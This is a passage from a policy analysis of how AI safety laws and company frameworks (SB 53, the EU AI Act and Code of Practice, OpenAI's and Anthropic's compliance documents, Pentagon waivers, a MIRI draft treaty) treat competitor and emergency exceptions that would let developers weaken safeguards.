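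The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by the model itself, or a model evading control. The law doesn't set thresholds or safeguards itself, and it doesn't limit how much catastrophic risk a company may take, so a company could describe the risk, explain why it accepts it and release the model.

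SB 53 therefore mostly enforces what companies have chosen to write. METR (2026) describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding, since a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

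A company may change its framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text is unclear on whether the change can take effect before publication. If it can, a company that loosened a safeguard on 1 June in response to a rival could wait until 1 July to tell anyone. The text also sets no standard for the justification, so "our competitor has released a similar model" might be enough.

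### Whether a competitor exception is lawful

SB 53 does not forbid a competitor exception. A company must describe how it applies safeguards, and it could say that it applies weaker ones when a rival is careless. If it then followed that rule, it would be complying with its framework.

Putting the exception in the legal framework would still let a court judge its use. If the competitor clause in OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework were also in the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court to decide whether OpenAI had confirmed that a rival was careless. But a clause that let a company adjust its safeguards "as it considers appropriate" would give a court almost nothing to examine.

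SB 53 can make a company stick to its answers to the seven questions, but it doesn't require the company to answer them. That gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. They could also keep a detailed exception in a voluntary policy and leave it out of the legal one.

SB 53 rejects the common argument that a company can relax its safeguards if a rival's chatbot already gives the same advice, such as how to make weapons. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information only if the public can already get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large, general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar rule.

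The rule has a gap, because if someone copied the rival's answers onto a public website, the website would arguably be a source other than a foundation model. A company might also argue that its own model doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack that another model would have made possible anyway, though this argument is weak if the attacker used the company's model. The definition only determines which risks the company has to address in its framework and reports, and does not oblige the company to reduce them.

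### Penalties and detection

The maximum fine of $1 million is less than one day's revenue even for a company with annual revenue of $500 million. Suppose a company would earn an extra $20 million by releasing a model early under an exception whose conditions it hasn't met, and the attorney general has a 50% chance of discovering and proving the violation. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to remove the incentive.

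The fines could exceed $1 million, because SB 53 doesn't specify whether running a model with weakened filters for a month is one violation or many. A finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would also embarrass it, and might help people suing it on other grounds, because the law leaves other legal duties in place. Still, a company confident that its lapse would count as a single violation could treat the fine as a minor business expense.

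The attorney general also has to learn of a violation before acting on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions. This is a serious problem for a competitor exception, because a company may violate it by invoking it with too little evidence about a rival, and outsiders rarely see that evidence.

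SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a violation that they have reasonable cause to believe has happened. They may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. A safety researcher who knew that the company had relaxed its filters because of a rumour would at least have a way to report it.

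From January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it has complied with the state's framework requirements. The auditor must explain any material deviations, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. METR points out that the audit covers procedure, not whether the models are safe. An auditor could report that a company had used a competitor exception without meeting its conditions, but not that the conditions were too weak. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California does, so companies may find it harder to leave the terms of an exception vague.

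The statutes set out what a company may write and who could challenge it. Until a court rules on a case, it will be unclear how aggressively an attorney general would pursue a company that cited a foreign rival, or how much evidence a judge would expect the company to have had. Judges who know little about AI may well defer to a company's account of a fast-moving competitor.

### What companies put in their legal documents

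OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for regulators while keeping their older safety policies, so readers need to check which document contains a given exception.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. It has no competitor clause. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk".

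On a plain reading, this is stricter than the competitor clause in the Preparedness Framework. In the earlier example, a second model with a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophic attack adds only 0.2 percentage points to the total risk. OpenAI might decide that this increase is not meaningful, and the competitor clause could then permit weaker safeguards. But the legal framework concerns the risk from OpenAI's own model, which is still 2%. If OpenAI considered anything above 1% unacceptable, it could not release the model, whatever its rival had done.

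But OpenAI gives no such number. It makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its risk assessments may draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models". It could therefore let a rival's release influence what it considers acceptable without calling this an exception. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, as in its older policy, but its lowest tier for cyberattacks covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", with no date, so a rival's downloadable model might count as one of those resources.

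A court might also have to decide whether the legal framework includes the older policy's competitor clause. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that it does, because OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. The argument is not very convincing, because OpenAI refers to that appendix only for details of governance, and it could easily have included the exception in the legal framework if it wanted the exception to have legal effect.

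OpenAI could still add it later. Its legal department oversees updates to the framework. Material changes go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which does not require their approval. The company would then publish the change and its justification within 30 days.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. According to Anthropic, the framework describes how the company tests for and responds to cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the list. Neither the original description nor the updated one mentions a competitor exception, but a summary might easily omit one.

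Anthropic's best-known provisions about competitors are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it handles legal requirements in separate documents, and that "catastrophic risk" in the policy has its plain meaning, not the one in SB 53. If Anthropic had a clear lead and failed to delay a dangerous model, it would therefore be breaking its best-known safety promise, which is in Appendix A, but probably not its legal compliance framework. The attorney general would have to show that the compliance framework contained the same duty, or that Anthropic had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

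When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices "as competition intensifies". Two months later, it dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy, partly because of competition. These positions are consistent, since Anthropic made the change openly and the promise to pause was not a transparency practice, but they show that the law protected little of the older policy.

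Companies have a decent reason to keep two documents. If every ambitious goal became enforceable on publication, they would publish fewer of them. Anthropic's voluntary policy discusses threats that SB 53 barely touches, such as AI systems speeding up AI research, and Anthropic might have written it more guardedly if a mistake could lead to a lawsuit. The drawback is that, because the company has a legal duty to follow "its framework", readers may assume a promise is binding when it appears only in the voluntary policy.

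Outsiders also have trouble following changes to the legal documents. Zhu found that Anthropic's changelog lists four versions of the compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company had withdrawn the first three from its portal, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't compare the texts. Zhu also found that some security audit commitments moved from the Responsible Scaling Policy to the compliance framework in February 2026, and that Anthropic's account of the revision never connected the two.

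Material changes have not become easier to identify since SB 53 began requiring companies to justify them. In Zhu's sample, by the strict standard, 60% of material changes could not be identified by readers in three revisions made before the law took effect, compared with 67% in five revisions made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to say whether the law had any effect, but it might not have, because a company can justify changing its policy without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction.

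Such a list would be especially useful for competitor exceptions, which can be a single sentence long. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added a provision to version 3.0 of its framework that lets it consider marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to deploy a model. A company making a similar change today could satisfy SB 53 with a general explanation that it had improved its decision-making process.

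California could narrow exceptions considerably without banning them. It could require companies to list every competitor or emergency exception in their SB 53 framework, name who decides whether to use it, and send the state the evidence when they do. Under SB 53, large developers already send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models, normally every three months. A company could use the same channel to report what it knew about a rival without giving the rival useful information.

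### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that the Code itself isn't binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the part on safety. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

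The Code lets a company compare a new model with a reference model already on the market, but this works very differently from a competitor exception. The company may treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" only if the reference model itself counts as safe and the company knows enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison. A company will usually know that much only about its own models. The new model must also not introduce materially different dangers or score higher on relevant capability tests.

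According to METR, a company that meets this test need not hire an outside evaluator for the new model. OpenAI also relies on the test as one reason not to update a model's report. The company must still keep the risk at an acceptable level. The Code allows less testing of a safe model because another model is safe, whereas OpenAI's competitor clause allows weaker safeguards because a rival is careless. The Code's use of comparison is much better, and it gives a company no advantage when a rival behaves badly.

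Competitors could still influence a company's decisions, because signatories write their own criteria for "acceptable" risk and one of them might propose a criterion based on what rivals have already released. The main protection against this is that signatories must send their frameworks to a regulator, the European AI Office. Zhu notes that updates must reach the Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The European Commission, which the Office is part of, can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

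The company would have to defend its reasoning to the Commission, which can see the criteria, can impose a large fine and doesn't profit from the release. The Commission should therefore be harder to persuade than the company's own leadership, though it might still accept a weak competitor test, particularly if European governments feared driving away the best models.

### Exceptions for governments

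SB 53 contains two exceptions that concern the federal government rather than competitors. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body.

If a defence agency's contract forbids a developer to reveal that a model exists, the duty to publish a report on that model would probably not apply. A contract for a model without the filters that the developer's framework requires would be a harder case. The developer could argue that it can't keep both promises, and California could reply that the developer created the conflict by signing the contract. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar excuse from Hungary, but SB 53 has no rule against conflicts of a developer's own making.

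A developer can rely on the contract exception without an emergency and without telling California. The law also lets a company redact its published documents to protect national security, but there the company must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. A similar duty for federal contracts would let a court examine a disputed case later.

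Both exceptions are easy to miss because one is in a definition and the other is among the closing provisions, outside the section that lists developers' duties. Anyone checking whether a new AI bill allows for national security or foreign rivals should read its definitions and closing provisions as closely as its main prohibitions.

The EU's exclusion is broader. Under Article 2(3), the AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by public bodies or private companies. The exclusion requires no official's permission and has no time limit. Its main limit is the word "exclusively", because if a government also uses a system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion has a constitutional basis, since EU governments have kept responsibility for their own national security, but it leaves some of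 the most dangerous uses of AI outside Europe's main AI law.

Article 46 is much more carefully designed. It concerns "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in policing or to run critical infrastructure, which normally have to pass an assessment before anyone can sell or use them. Once those rules apply, a national authority may allow a particular system to be used before the assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The permission lasts only for a limited period while the assessment continues, and the authority must conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

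In an urgent case, police or civil protection authorities may start using a system first and ask for permission during or soon after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard everything it has produced.

In the United States, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. The January 2023 version requires approval from three senior officials before certain of these weapons are developed and again before they are used in the field. The deputy secretary of defense may waive this review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the separate legal review. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver. A law passed in 2024 requires the department to list waivers in annual reports to Congress.

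| Exception | Who decides | How long it lasts | Who must be told | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, federal contracts | The developer at first; a court if someone challenges it | As long as the conflict | Nobody | Duties that don't conflict with the contract |
| AI Act, national security | The government or company using the system, unless a court disagrees | No limit | Nobody | Other national and international law |
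| AI Act, Article 46 permission | A national authority | A limited period, until the assessment is complete | The Commission and other member states | The Act's substantive requirements |
| AI Act, Article 46 urgent use | Police or civil protection authorities, then a national authority | Until the authority rules on the request | The national authority, without undue delay | A duty to stop and discard the results if refused |
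| Directive 3000.09 waiver | The deputy secretary of defense | No limit in the directive | Congress, in annual reports | Legal review |

The Article 46 permission does better on the seven questions than any of the company clauses. The would-be seller doesn't make the decision, the body that does can't waive certain minimum requirements, and the normal rule returns without anyone having to prove that the emergency is over. A frontier developer could similarly have to ask a regulator for permission to release a model under weaker safeguards. Any permission would last perhaps 60 days, after which the developer would have to apply again. Fifteen days for objections would also suit a fast AI race better than the three months of talks in the naval treaty of 1936.

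Companies might object that no regulator could judge a rival's secret models so quickly. This would be difficult, but it would be difficult for the company too, and a regulator could at least demand information from the rival if both companies were in its territory. The procedure would be less useful if the rival were foreign, because the company might know as much about it as the government does.

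The Pentagon waiver is a more realistic guide to what governments will accept when they fear an enemy. "Urgent military need" is a loose standard, and the department alone decides whether it is met. But the waiver requires one senior official to take responsibility, and one review still applies in any emergency. Most of the company provisions lack at least one of these safeguards.

### Commitments between states

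The United States and China have made a few joint statements about AI, but they have not published an agreement that limits its development. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement had no exception for emergencies. It also did not define human control or provide for inspections or withdrawal.

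A promise without an exception may be easier to abandon than a treaty with a withdrawal clause, even though it can look stricter, because a government can stop following a statement without giving notice. The other side may not learn of the change until a crisis. The two governments' hotline for AI incidents would be a good way to give notice, if both agreed to use it for that.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 with much stricter terms. It would ban training AI systems above certain limits and put large collections of advanced chips under international monitoring. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice by citing extraordinary events, the usual ground for withdrawing from arms-control treaties.

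Unlike members leaving those treaties, a state leaving MIRI's treaty would not regain its freedom to build the banned technology. During the notice period, it would have to help inspectors ensure that it could not develop dangerous AI afterwards, including by handing over or disabling its monitored chips. Other members could still act against it if it tried to build such systems after leaving.

These terms address the weakness that North Korea's exit exposed in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also help with a problem in Gan's model, in which a secret restart becomes more dangerous the longer a pause lasts. A state that had to give up its chips before leaving could not use the notice period to prepare for a race.

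The obvious objection is that a government which believes its survival depends on having superintelligence will not give up the means to build it. It would leave the treaty illegally, and the other members would have to stop it by force or give up. The draft acknowledges that enforcement might require force. Strict exit terms might also keep some states from joining, as Helfer's work on treaty exits suggests, and a treaty without China or the United States would do little to stop a race between them.

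A less demanding treaty could let a member that felt threatened suspend one limit while inspections continued, as long as it kept its chips under seal and the other members had time to respond. Such a treaty would be easier to join, and its exception would resemble the matching clause in the 1936 naval treaty. But this works only if exceeding one limit would not itself be catastrophic. MIRI's draft rests on the belief that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, and anyone who believes this has little reason to include an exception for a state that wants to build one first.
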